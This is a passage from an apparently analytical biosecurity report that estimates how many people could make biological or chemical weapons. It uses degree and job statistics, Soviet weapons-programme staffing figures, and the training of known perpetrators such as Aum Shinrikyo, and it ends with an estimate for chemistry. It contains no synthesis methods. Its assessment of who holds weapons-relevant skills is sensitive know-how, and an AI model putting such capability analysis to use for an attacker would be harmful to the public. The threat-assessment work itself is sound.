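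Job counts can quickly start to miss capable people. According to the National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996), Russian institutes employed close to a million scientists and engineers in 1991 but only 650,000–750,000 in 1994. Recorded emigration from the science sector was slightly over 2,000 people a year, which explains about 2% of the fall. Most of the others presumably retired or took different work in Russia, so a count of scientific jobs would no longer include them. The data didn't show whether the best people had left the institutes, though several directors told the National Research Council that many of their best had gone into business.

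A narrower estimate from the National Academies is that about 5,000 Russian doctors, scientists, engineers and students left specialities relevant to infectious disease in 2001, out of a workforce of 100,000. The estimate combines government data with the views of Russian statistical analysts and American visa officials in Moscow, which is sensible where official data are sparse. At that rate, the job count would miss 50,000 people after ten years. Many of them would be doctors who had never done research, so the share with the relevant skills could be very low.

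### Neighbouring trades

Veterinarians, brewers and people who make medicines may all work with microorganisms or living cells, but a count of biology doctorates leaves most of them out. Veterinarians usually have a professional degree, which the Survey of Earned Doctorates doesn't cover, and a brewer may have a degree in food science or no degree. Job statistics list them under their own occupations, which analysts rarely add to a count of laboratory biologists. (Clandestine drug chemists pose a similar problem for chemical estimates.)

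The Soviet biological weapons programme offers some evidence that these skills carry over. *Toxic Archipelago* (Smithson, 1999), a Stimson Center study, reports that 10,000 of the programme's staff worked on diseases of plants and animals. When the weapons institutes cut staff in the 1990s, engineers who left reportedly found jobs at biotechnology companies around Moscow, while scientists went into banking and computing. Some civilian production engineers could therefore probably have moved into weapons work.

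But these trades cover only part of the work. A brewer knows how to keep a large culture healthy but has no reason to have learned reverse genetics. If reverse genetics is the reference skill, most brewers should be grouped with everyone else, of whom about 0.1% are assumed to have it. The share should be much higher among people who develop viral vaccines.

In Hear This Idea's *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink says that scientists in gene therapy, cancer research and vaccine development now engineer viruses to deliver treatments. He worries that their methods could be applied to dangerous viruses. People with doctorates in cancer biology or bioengineering may therefore have the relevant skill, but Righetti's two broad groups leave out both fields. Esvelt's first route includes them because it starts from all doctorates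 in the life sciences and bioengineering.

### The Soviet weapons programme

Former staff of state weapons programmes have the most relevant experience, but civilian statistics don't distinguish them from other scientists. The Soviet programme is a useful case because the United States and its allies later paid scientists from it to do civilian research, and so had to decide which staff mattered.

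Published figures for the programme's total staff include 60,000 in *Biological Weapons* (2000) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress; 65,000 in Smithson; and about 70,000 in *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. All three rely on Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, so they don't independently confirm one another. Alibek's own figures also vary. Smithson and Issues in Science and Technology give Biopreparat 40,000 employees, but in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999) he told Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 there and that Biopreparat had over half of the programme's personnel, which would make the total less than 64,000.

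Any of these totals includes a great many support staff. At one institute near Moscow that still had 120 employees in 1999, only 35 to 40 were scientists. Officials therefore tried to narrow the total to people with important knowledge:

| Origin of the figure | Who counted | People | Share of 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibek, reported by Smithson | Key scientists and engineers at Biopreparat | 9,000 | 14% |
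| US officials, reported by Smithson | Biological specialists with critical knowledge | 7,000 | 11% |
| Science centre official, reported by GAO | Senior scientists who could pose a significant risk | Up to 5,000 | 8% |
| The same official | Those scientists plus 10,000 others with weapons-relevant skills | Up to 15,000 | 23% |

The science centre is the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which distributed much of the research money.

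Smithson gives an explicit test only for nuclear scientists, who passed if they knew all aspects of a weapon system or had deep skill in a specialised part of one. About 2,000 of 50,000–60,000 passed, or 3–4%. An equally strict test would have left 2,200–2,600 of the biological staff, about a third of the officials' figure of 7,000.

The nuclear figures also show how much the share of skilled people depends on the total. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* cites January 1992 testimony by Robert Gates, then CIA director, that nearly a million people worked on producing nuclear weapons and one or two thousand could design them. The number of designers is about the same as Smithson's core, but the total is almost twenty times larger, so the share drops to 0.1–0.2%. Applying a skill share from one workforce to another would be a mistake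 without checking who each total includes.

GAO staff visited six of the biological institutes in December 1999 and learned that they had 4,500 employees, about 500 of them senior scientists with a weapons background. That 11% share is consistent with the figure of 7,000, but it was probably lower before the institutes lost up to half their staff, because they had tried to keep their senior people. One of the six, at Obolensk, lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28% of its PhD scientists, according to Issues in Science and Technology. If all six had shrunk in that way, senior scientists would have made up about 7% of the original staff. That share of 65,000 people is about 4,600, which is closer to the science centre official's 5,000. Production plants probably had a smaller share of senior scientists than these research institutes, so even 4,600 may be too high.

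Estimates that cover every type of weapon vary even more. The National Research Council reported the science centre's figures for Russia as a core of 10,000–20,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, plus 40,000–50,000 others with knowledge that a hostile state might want. Five years later, GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) reported that science centre officials estimated there were 30,000–75,000 *senior* scientists across the Soviet Union, not counting junior scientists and technicians. The American working figures in Smithson total 12,500: 2,000 nuclear, 3,500 chemical and 7,000 biological specialists. They leave out missile experts, whom the science centres included, but much of the gap is probably due to different definitions of "senior".

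Money may also have affected the count. The scientists' own governments certified who had weapons expertise, and GAO found that the US State Department could not independently verify this. Smithson notes that a government could exaggerate a scientist's background to win a grant or play it down to protect a programme it wanted to keep. The focus on senior scientists also excluded technicians, some of whom had learned sensitive details about weapons, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

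The workforce total overcounted skilled people at least fourfold if the highest estimate, 15,000 skilled people, is right, and ninefold if the number was 7,000. Civilian statistics undercount skilled people. The programme recruited top graduates of medical and science schools, so a good count of Soviet degrees would have included them, but an estimate based on it would have treated them as no more likely to be skilled than other graduates. After 1992, a count of jobs would have listed some of them as bank staff.

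Most of these people are now past working age. If the 7,000 specialists had been spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 64 in 1992, about 1,000 would still be under 65. The actual number is more likely a few hundred, because several institute directors told the National Research Council in the mid-1990s that their scientists were over 50 on average. Very few seem to have gone to work for hostile states. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005) identifies one known case, in which 10 to 12 researchers moved to Iran, mostly from institutes outside the weapons programme.

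Other past programmes add few people to the count. South Africa's had no more than a handful of researchers, according to Leitenberg. Jaffe's *US sponsors Iraqi scientists* cites an estimate by the analyst Jonathan Tucker that Iraq trained more than a thousand PhDs in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons work combined. The staff of any secret programme running today are a bigger gap in the statistics, because outsiders cannot reliably count them.

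### Teams

All of these figures count individuals, but several people who each lack part of the skill may have all of it between them. Suppose a task requires two skills, and 100 people have only the first, 100 have only the second, and ten have both. A count of capable individuals gives ten. But anyone in the first group could work with anyone in the second, which makes 10,000 possible pairs. If nobody can be in two pairs at once, up to 100 pairs could exist alongside the ten people who need no partner, for a total of up to 110 capable individuals or pairs. Multiplying filters for the two skills would have removed 200 of the 210 people who could contribute.

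The main objection is that recruiting and coordinating other people is hard. Suppose that each person in the example has a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to carry out an attack, regardless of what anyone else wants. The expected number of willing people among the ten who have both skills is one in 100,000, while the expected number of pairs in which both people are willing is one in 100 million, a thousand times lower. The two numbers are equal only if one person in a thousand is willing. The two people in a pair would also have to find each other, and approaching the wrong person could alert the police. Larger teams are more likely to be discovered. If each of ten members has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, it stays secret only 60% of the time.

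This calculation's weak point is its assumption that people become willing independently. Members of a cult or militant group, such as Aum Shinrikyo, already know and trust each other, and they may share the intent. Some members of a team may not know its purpose. Smithson interviewed two former Soviet weapons scientists who didn't know until their first day that they would be working with dangerous pathogens, and an institute director who took about two years to realise that his research was for weapons. A small group would find it much harder than a state to hide its purpose from its staff for that long. Counting individuals is reasonable for lone attackers, but for organised groups the analyst also needs to know how many groups could bring the right people together, which degree and job statistics don't measure.

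The table lists likely additions to a count of people with doctorates. Righetti's three groups already include the undergraduates and amateurs, so an analyst who uses all three should add only the 2,250 former doctoral students whom the 1% skill share misses.

| Group | Likely addition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students, US | About 1,100 | Enrolment, with an assumed third at a 20% skill share |
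| People who quit a doctorate, US | About 2,500 | Assumed dropout rate and skill share |
| Biology undergraduates, US | 530–5,300 | Degrees awarded, at a skill share of 0.1–1% |
| Community laboratory members, world | Probably well under 4,300 | The membership needed to reach that number |
| Self-taught people working at home | **No defensible number** | Nobody registers them |
| Countries with poor or late statistics | Varies by country | Updated graduate figures, or local estimates like the Russian one |
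| Veterinarians, brewers and makers of medicines | Depends on the skill share | Job or licensing records give a headcount, but the skill share is a guess |
| Researchers in gene therapy and similar fields | Depends on the fields already counted | A longer list of doctorate fields |
| Former Soviet weapons specialists | A few hundred | 7,000 specialists, reduced for age |
| Staff of current secret state programmes | **No defensible number** | Outsiders cannot count them |
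| Teams with complementary skills | **No defensible number** | Depends on who could recruit whom |

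## What the training of known perpetrators shows

The estimates so far are of how many people with credentials could do the work. Analysts can also study people who tried to get biological or chemical agents, to see how many had relevant training and whether they got further than those without it.

### What the case collections record

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a study for the US National Defense University that Carus last revised in 2001, collected twentieth-century cases involving biological agents. Carus confirmed 180 cases in which the perpetrators acted outside any government, and sorted them by training:

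| Scientific or medical training | Terrorist | Criminal | Other or unclear | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 4 | 17 | 2 | 23 |
| None known | 6 | 24 | 6 | 36 |
| No information | 17 | 15 | 89 | 121 |

A physician or a PhD-level microbiologist took part in 16 of the 23 cases in the top row. Excluding the 121 cases without information in the bottom row, 39% of cases involved someone with training. That share is probably too high, because 91 of the excluded cases were anthrax threats, which Carus attributes to people with no technical expertise. Counting those 91 as untrained puts the share between 13% and 29%, depending on how many of the other 30 involved someone with training.

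Training seems to have helped. In the 36 cases without it, the perpetrators obtained an agent in only six (five, according to another passage) and used one only once, when a prison inmate injected a guard with infected blood. Carus gives no matching totals for trained perpetrators. But people acting alone used an agent in 12 cases, so in about 11 of them the perpetrator had either training or a background Carus could not establish.

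Some perpetrators who lacked the necessary skills recruited someone who had them. In two murders, in 1910 and 1933, the instigator enlisted a doctor. Small groups generally had one member with scientific or technical skills. The Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon that contaminated restaurant salad bars in 1984, relied on a nurse and a trained laboratory technician, neither of whom would have appeared in a count of doctorates.

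In *Foundational Datasets*, Binder (2025) describes a University of Maryland database of 541 individuals who used or tried to use chemical, biological or radiological agents between 1932 and 2024. Of these, 54 had some postgraduate education, 51 had some undergraduate education, 38 had finished only high school and five had not finished high school. The education of the other 393 is unknown. People with postgraduate education make up 36% of those whose education is on record but only 10% of all 541. About 14% of American adults have an advanced degree, which is between those two figures, so the data don't show whether perpetrators are more or less educated than the public.

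Medicine, including pharmacology, is the most common field among those the database records, and degrees in microbiology and chemical engineering are also prominent. Binder nevertheless concludes that perpetrators generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Both could be true, since a medical degree can involve very little laboratory work and most of the 541 perpetrators have no recorded degree.

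Twelve individuals in the database killed at least five people each, 203 in total, and only one of the twelve was known to have an advanced education. That is one of the 54 people with postgraduate education (1.9%), compared with 11 of the other 487 (2.3%), so people with postgraduate education were no more likely to have killed five or more. This seems to contradict Carus, but the number of deaths is a poor measure of laboratory skill. About three-quarters of the people in the database pursued chemical agents, and someone can kill several people with a poison without doing any laboratory work.

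Education may not affect who tries, either. Maryland Today's *Researchers Study Characteristics of Extremists Who Pursue Chemical, Biological Weapons* describes a study in which Thomas Guarrieri and Collin Meisel compared extremists who pursued these weapons with other violent extremists. They found no evidence that education made a difference, although older people, students and the jobless were more likely to pursue the weapons. Their data came partly from a forerunner of Binder's database, so gaps in the education records could have hidden an effect. Still, the result doesn't support Righetti's assumption that people with laboratory biology PhDs are ten times as likely as those with STEM bachelor's degrees to try to make a virus as a weapon.

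### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, led by Shoko Asahara, worked on both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites Japanese estimates that the cult had about $1 billion in assets, and reports that its science ministry had more than 300 members. Much of what outsiders know about the programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, who interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult.

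Seiichi Endo led the biological work. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine as an undergraduate and then virology at PhD level. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the team that made the nerve agent sarin, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Judged by degrees, Endo was at least as well qualified as Tsuchiya. He would have ranked highly in an estimate like Esvelt's, which treats virologists as the people most likely to have the skill.

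The results were the reverse. The cult released biological material several times between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed nobody. Its two main sarin attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Even the chemical programme fell well short of its aims. In 1994 the cult tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to get a large production plant working again.

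Danzig's explanation is that Endo had the wrong speciality. He was a virologist, but the cult worked with bacteria, and Danzig says that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" that comes from practice. A trained chemist, by contrast, can follow a recipe using familiar materials. If that is right, the usual proxies are too coarse, because the American doctorate survey puts virologists and bacteriologists in the same broad field. Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and classes the cult's biological staff as novices, although by her own definition someone with Endo's studies looks more like a sub-expert.

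Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks the most plausible reason for the failure is that the cult never had a strain capable of causing disease. If so, the later laboratory work would have failed no matter who did it, and the case is weaker evidence about Endo's laboratory skill. A bacteriologist might have noticed the problem, however, so a lack of skill could still be part of the explanation. Bleek also thinks several other mistakes would probably have stopped the cult even if it had had a disease-causing strain. He attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that another group might be more competent.

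Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that sound scientific judgement is hard to maintain in a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent organisation. Global Security Newswire's accounts fit this view, since they describe senior members exaggerating their progress to please Asahara and the cult shelving its programmes several times after brushes with the police. But the chemists worked for the same leader under the same pressure, so the atmosphere can explain the difference between the two programmes only if it harms biology more. This is possible, because living organisms behave less predictably and a team needs honest reports of what went wrong.

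Each explanation affects a headcount differently. If Endo had the wrong speciality, analysts should count skilled people separately for each kind of agent. If the cult mainly lacked a harmful strain, its problem was access, and its failure is not a reason to lower the skill share. If its management was to blame, the number of capable individuals may be a poor guide to what groups can do. One case isn't enough to establish which explanation is right, especially as the cult's chemical and biological programmes overlapped. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports that Endo's department was responsible for both kinds of research and that he worked closely with Tsuchiya.

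### Insiders, al-Qaeda and a recent case

The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He had a PhD in microbiology and about twenty years' experience at the Army's research institute, where he worked on anthrax vaccines. If the department is right, he is the clearest case of a perpetrator whose degree, experience and access all matched the task. But the National Research Council's review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

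Even if Ivins did send the letters, training is only part of the explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) argues that the anthrax seems to have come from an American biodefence laboratory with far greater capabilities than any terrorist could achieve. Nobody knows what Ivins could have done without such a laboratory. Binder finds that sophisticated attempts with biological agents are extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. An earlier perpetrator, a Japanese physician and bacteriologist named Suzuki, had both medical training and laboratory experience. He infected at least 66 people before his arrest in 1966.

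Al-Qaeda also looked for people with credentials. Around 1999 it recruited Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani government biologist. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences from a Californian university, later took up the work, and the 9/11 Commission reported that he spent several months of 2001 trying to grow anthrax in Afghanistan. No public evidence shows that either man produced a usable weapon. But the American-led invasion cut the effort short in late 2001, so they may have lacked time as much as skill. By Righetti's figures, even graduates who eventually succeed usually need more than a few months.

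In a more recent case, Pascale Ferrier pleaded guilty in an American court in 2023 to sending letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, to President Trump and to officials in Texas in 2020. The letters injured nobody. Her lawyer told the court that she had a master's degree in engineering. A count of STEM graduates would therefore include her, although an engineering degree is not evidence of skill in biology.

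Toxins such as ricin dominate the recent record. Binder's team has started a separate database of crimes without an ideological motive, which so far contains 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023. All of its biological events involved toxins rather than living organisms. In some of the chemical cases, the perpetrators' jobs mattered more than their education. For example, a criminal group in Hawaii that released an irritant in nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017 had access to such chemicals through a business it ran.

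| Perpetrator | Training | Experience with that kind of agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endo | Veterinary studies, then PhD-level virology | Little; trained on viruses, worked with bacteria | No known casualties |
| Tsuchiya | Master's in organic chemistry | Closely related training | Two attacks that killed 20 people |
| Ivins (Justice Department's conclusion) | PhD in microbiology | About twenty years | Five deaths |
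| Suzuki | Physician and bacteriologist | Considerable laboratory experience | At least 66 infections |
| The Rajneeshees' nurse and technician | Nursing; laboratory training | Technician could grow bacteria | An outbreak of food poisoning |
| Rauf | Government biologist | Unclear | No known weapon |
| Sufaat | Bachelor's in biological sciences | Unclear | No known weapon |
| Ferrier | Master's in engineering | None known | Toxin letters, no injuries |

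Among these people, success is more closely associated with relevant experience than with level of degree. But these are famous cases, chosen partly because of how they turned out, and the tasks were very different. Contaminating food is far easier than what the cult in Japan attempted.

### Why attackers' degrees don't give the skill share

The share of successful attackers who had doctorates depends on who tries as well as on who is capable. If half of them had doctorates, it wouldn't follow that half of all capable people have doctorates, or that half of people with doctorates are capable. Righetti's model treats capability and attempts separately, so its figures can show how much this matters. The table multiplies each group's size by the share who would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year (0.3 per million PhDs, 0.03 per million STEM bachelors and 0.01 per million of everyone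 else), and then by the skill share.

| Group | Capable people | Attempts a year | Laboratory successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 30,000 (7%) | 0.045 (2%) | 0.009 (53%) |
| STEM bachelors | 200,000 (47%) | 0.6 (23%) | 0.006 (35%) |
| Everyone else | 200,000 (47%) | 2 (76%) | 0.002 (12%) |

PhDs make up 7% of the capable people, 2% of those who try and 53% of those who succeed. An analyst who took 53% as the PhDs' share of capable people would overstate that share more than sevenfold, and one who looked only at attempts would wrongly conclude that PhDs hardly matter. The rates of trying are guesses, but the three shares will differ in any model where some groups are more likely to try than others.

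To estimate from past cases what share of people with a given degree could carry out an attack, an analyst would need to know how many of them tried and how many of those succeeded. Even then, the success rate would describe only those who tried, who may not be typical of people with that degree. They could be unusually persistent, which would make the estimate too high, or unusually erratic, which would make it too low.

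There are also far too few cases to compare trained and untrained perpetrators reliably. A study would need about 200 people in each group to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 10% one with reasonable confidence, and Carus's collection has only 23 cases with a trained perpetrator. The result for untrained perpetrators, one use in 36 cases, is compatible with an underlying rate from about 0.1% to 15%. That range allows only for chance, not for missing or misclassified cases.

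### Cases that nobody recorded

Missing cases could be a bigger problem than the small number of known ones. Carus notes that investigators learned of the Rajneeshees' programme only after the cult collapsed. An official report had earlier blamed the outbreak on restaurant workers' poor hygiene. The Japanese authorities seem not to have known about Aum's biological work until after the 1995 subway attack, although the cult had been spraying material around Tokyo. An individual who tried quietly and failed would be much harder to notice than either group.

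Researchers keep finding older cases. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version of the Maryland event database, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The current version has 593 events up to 2024, and the team searched earlier years again for events that it had missed or that had only recently come to light.

Unrecorded failures make attackers look more capable than they are. Suppose ten biology graduates are known to have tried to make a weapon and four succeeded, a rate of 40%. If another 30 gave up unnoticed, the true rate is 10%. Some people who gave up may be on record for something else. Binder counts 32 plots that the perpetrators themselves abandoned, and in 12 of them they went on to plan a conventional attack. Others who carried out bombings or shootings may have first considered chemical or biological weapons without leaving any trace.

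Other gaps work in the opposite direction. The Maryland database of individuals cannot include anyone investigators never identified, and skilled attackers may be better at avoiding identification. It also relies on public sources, mainly press reports based on what officials choose to release. More than a third of the people in it were active in the United States, probably because American courts publish more than most other countries' courts do. Reporters are more likely to mention that a suspect is a microbiologist than that one has no degree, which would inflate the share of trained people among those with a known education.

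### What an estimate can use

A few well-documented cases are enough to disprove any simple rule that equates a degree with the ability to carry out an attack. Endo's case shows that advanced study in a closely related field is not sufficient, and the Rajneeshee case shows that some attacks don't require a doctorate. The cases also support treating technicians as a separate group and recording which organisms people have worked with as well as their degrees.

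The cases above can't confirm or refute a figure such as Righetti's 20% for PhDs, because none of them involved reverse genetics, the reference skill in most of the published estimates. A virologist's failure with bacteria is weak evidence about how virologists would do with viruses, and someone mailing a toxin provides no evidence about that.

Better records would help with some of this. Binder points out that the reports prepared for judges before sentencing would be especially valuable, but privacy rules usually keep them closed. Interviews with people in prison or since released could fill in details of their education and experience, although researchers would first have to address the ethics. The most useful interviews might be with people who gave up, because they could explain whether they lacked the skill, the materials or the patience.

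## Running the estimate for chemistry

Most of the known perpetrators pursued chemical agents, but nearly all the published estimates of skilled people are about biology. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for chemistry like Esvelt's or Righetti's. The closest is Smithson's figure of 3,500 Soviet chemical weapons specialists, which covers a single state programme and dates from the 1990s.

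Other writers have described how hard it is to make chemical weapons but have not given a number that an analyst could use in the estimate. Tucker (2010) argues that the know-how for chemical weapons is more accessible than that for biological or nuclear ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Responding to Chemical Attacks* stresses that making chemical warfare agents is often difficult, particularly in home laboratories. Both can be right, since making a chemical agent can be easier than growing a pathogen and still be beyond most people.

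The estimate below covers the United States, where the data are best. Its reference skill is preparing an unfamiliar compound from a published method, in a small amount and without supervision. Many chemists do this for legitimate reasons, so it is a fair counterpart to reverse genetics in the biological estimates.

### The latest figures

| | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry bachelor's degrees | 12,573 | 2023 |
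| Chemistry doctorates | 2,738 | 2024 |
| Chemists' jobs | 84,900 | 2025 |
| Chemical technicians' jobs | About 55,000 | Recent years |
| Chemical engineers' jobs | About 20,000 | Recent years |
| American Chemical Society members, worldwide | 97,294 | May 2026 |

Chemistry World reported the bachelor's figure from an analysis of federal data by Donna Nelson, a former president of the American Chemical Society. Biology produced more than ten times as many bachelor's graduates that year, nearly 131,000. Nelson also found about 3,100 chemistry doctorates in 2023, while NCSES counted 2,728. For 2024, NCSES counted 2,738, or 3,031 in its trend table, which uses the older field list.

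The number of chemists' jobs is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Chemists and Materials Scientists*. The number has grown slowly from the 76,540 reported in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*, though that survey left out the self-employed, whom the newer figure includes.

Counting by job title understates the number of chemical engineers. According to NCSES's *Employed college graduates, by level of highest degree*, 275,000 employed Americans had their highest degree in chemical engineering in 2023, and 119,000 of them worked as engineers of some kind. Those 119,000 are about six times the number of jobs titled "chemical engineer", so most of them must work under other engineering titles.

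The society's membership figure is easy to confuse with a much larger one. The American Chemical Society (2026) puts its "community" at 277,743, but 178,705 of those are community associates, who have signed up without becoming members. The American Chemical Society's *2025 ACS Annual Report* gives only the community total, which was then over 260,000. Using either total as the membership figure would overstate membership almost threefold. The trends also differ. In the year to May 2026 the community grew by 13% while membership fell by 2%, mostly because regular members in the United States left. Membership also includes students, about half or more of whom don't renew in a given year, and people in other countries. Like the microbiologists' membership figure, this one can show only that a very low estimate is wrong.

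### Building the stock

For biology, Righetti had to assume a steady growth rate to estimate the number of living graduates from the number graduating each year. Chemistry doesn't need that assumption, because NCES's *Degrees in chemistry, geology and earth science, and physics* (2020) lists the degrees awarded in every year from 1959–60 to 2018–19, which an analyst can add up. For the four missing years, the totals below use a straight line from the 2019 figures to Nelson's for 2023.

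| | Doctorates | Bachelor's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Classes still under 65 in 2023 | 36 (1988–2023) | 43 (1981–2023) |
| Degrees awarded to those classes | 88,000 | 480,000 |
| Size of the 2023 class | 3,100 | 12,573 |
| Effective cohorts | 28 | 38 |

For bachelor's degrees, using the growth rate for all STEM fields would make the chemistry count much too low. American universities awarded 11,331 chemistry bachelor's degrees in 1981, only a tenth fewer than in 2023, so the older classes count for nearly as much as the recent ones. Applying Righetti's 28 effective cohorts for all STEM bachelor's degrees would have given about 350,000 graduates instead of 480,000.

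A survey of graduates provides an independent check. NCSES found 95,000 employed people whose highest degree was a chemistry doctorate. Those without a job can be included by using the ratio for the physical sciences as a whole, where *Measures of population with a bachelor's or an advanced degree*, also from NCSES, counts 1,098,000 people and the employment table counts 953,000 with jobs. This raises the 95,000 to about 109,000. Because the survey covers people up to age 75, the comparable figure is the 88,000 plus the classes of 1977 to 1987, or 106,000.

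The match is closer than this method would normally produce. NCSES's *Physical sciences research doctorate recipients* shows that 37% of the 2024 chemistry doctorates went to people on temporary visas. Some of them will leave the country, while chemists with foreign doctorates move in, and the two flows seem to have roughly cancelled out.

### Where the graduates went

There are 480,000 chemistry bachelor's graduates of working age and 84,900 jobs for chemists. Most of the gap exists because chemistry is a common route into other professions. *A Matter of Degree*, a column by the economic consultancy The Perryman Group, reports that 64% of people with a chemistry bachelor's degree go on to an advanced degree, often in medicine. Data USA lists physicians among the three most common occupations of physical science graduates.

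Many of those who stay in chemistry also do other work:

| Employed people whose highest degree is in chemistry, 2023 | People |
|---|---|
| Physical scientists | 112,000 |
| Life scientists | 35,000 |
| Computing, engineering and other science occupations | 35,000 |
| Related occupations, such as health care and school teaching | 73,000 |
| Everything else | 115,000 |
| Total | 370,000 |

The 112,000 physical scientists fit the job figures reasonably well. Wagedex's *Chemistry Teachers, Postsecondary Salary*, which republishes federal data, lists 19,980 university chemistry teachers. Adding them to the 84,900 chemists gives about 105,000.

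Among employed people who stopped at a bachelor's degree, chemistry graduates are more likely than biology graduates to work in their own science. In the same NCSES table, 24% of these chemistry graduates are physical scientists, while 14% of the biology graduates are life scientists. Among people with doctorates, the share is higher for biology (53%) than for chemistry (44%).

### Chemists who don't make compounds

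Even a working chemist may lack the reference skill, because preparing compounds is one specialism among several. Analytical chemists identify what a substance contains, physical chemists study how matter behaves, and theoretical chemists mostly work on computers. The doctorate survey records these specialisms, so the 2,738 doctorates of 2024 can be split:

| Specialism | Doctorates | Share |
|---|---|---|
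| Organic, inorganic and polymer chemistry, which usually involve making compounds | 901 | 33% |
| Analytical, physical and theoretical chemistry, which often don't | 837 | 31% |
| General chemistry, chemical biology and unclassified | 1,000 | 37% |

Organic chemists, who are probably the closest match, number 519, or 19% of the total. Another 88 people earned doctorates in medicinal and pharmaceutical chemistry, but a count of chemistry doctorates misses them because the survey puts that field under health sciences. The labels are also less informative because the third row is large, and a "general" doctorate may reflect only how a university names its degrees, not what the student did.

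Jobs vary in the same way. About 11% of chemists work in testing laboratories, where the median pay is $66,140, compared with $105,930 in research and development. As with microbiologists, the lower pay suggests more routine work.

### A low and a high estimate

The skill shares in the next table are assumptions. No trial has measured how many chemistry graduates can prepare an unfamiliar compound, and no expert panel seems to have estimated it.

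For doctorates, the low share is 10%, which would be right if only organic chemists had the skill and half of them had lost it. The high share is 50%, which would be right if about three-quarters of chemists outside analytical, physical and theoretical chemistry had it. For other chemistry graduates, the low share is the 1% that Righetti uses for STEM graduates in biology. The high share is ten times that, because most undergraduate chemistry courses include laboratory work. The shares for engineers and technicians are cruder guesses.

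| Group | Headcount | Low share | High share | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry doctorates | 88,000 | 10% | 50% | 8,800 | 44,000 |
| Other chemistry graduates | 410,000 | 1% | 10% | 4,100 | 41,000 |
| Chemical engineering graduates | 275,000 | 1% | 5% | 2,750 | 13,750 |
| Chemical technicians | 55,000 | 2% | 20% | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **about 17,000** | **about 110,000** |

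The second row is the 480,000 bachelor's graduates minus about 69,000 who are probably already in the first row, because 78% of new chemistry doctorate holders have a bachelor's degree in the same broad field. The 69,000 is somewhat too high because some of those bachelor's degrees are foreign. A few technicians also have chemistry degrees and are counted twice.

The high total is six to seven times the low one, and the two rows for chemistry graduates account for more than three-quarters of the difference. Using the 2023 doctorate figures instead of the 2024 ones, or one NCSES field list instead of the other, would change the total by a few percent at most. Better degree data would therefore hardly narrow the range, but a trial in which graduates who have left chemistry do harmless laboratory work could narrow it a lot.

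Multiplying these totals by 3.5, Righetti's world multiplier, gives roughly 60,000 and 380,000 people worldwide. Both figures are probably too low, because the multiplier partly reflects wealth.

### Technicians, scale and controls

Most chemical technicians don't appear in a count of bachelor's degrees. They typically enter the field with an associate's degree, which usually takes two years, and many have only a certificate. My Next Move's *National Training for Chemical Technicians* lists 249 awards in chemical technology at Lake Jackson, Texas, none of them a bachelor's degree. By comparison, the University of California, Berkeley, awarded 133 bachelor's degrees in general chemistry.

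Depending on the job, someone who has spent ten years in a chemical plant may well have more relevant practice than a graduate who left the laboratory at 22. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes chemical technicians mainly as people who run tests for scientists. Chemical equipment operators, whom it counts as a separate occupation, may know a great deal about running one process and little about any other.

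Scale matters more in chemistry than in biology because a pathogen multiplies by itself, whereas a chemical does harm roughly in proportion to the amount released. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the most toxic agents are extremely dangerous to handle and deliver in the quantities needed to cause mass casualties. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists had relevant training and a large budget, but still had trouble producing and using chemical weapons.

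The reference skill covers only small amounts, so far fewer than the estimated 17,000 to 110,000 people could produce a chemical weapon on a large scale. The people who understand large-scale production are mostly engineers, while those who understand unfamiliar compounds are mostly synthetic chemists. An analyst would have to multiply by another small, unmeasured fraction to estimate how many people understand both.

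Governments also control the trade in many of the ingredients for chemical weapons. According to Tucker, the countries that had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2010 accounted for about 98% of the world's chemical industry. Because these controls limit access to ingredients rather than skill, tightening them would not change any number in the estimate.

At the other extreme, some attacks need no synthesis because the attacker uses a toxic industrial product. The estimate undercounts the people who could carry out those attacks by an unknown amount, and no count of chemists would correct it. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) reports that federal agencies consider the number of chemicals that could serve as weapons vast and growing. It also concludes that most publicly reported American plots from the 1970s to the mid-2010s failed. But plots fail for many reasons,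 including arrests, so this is weak evidence about the plotters' skill.

### Drug makers without degrees

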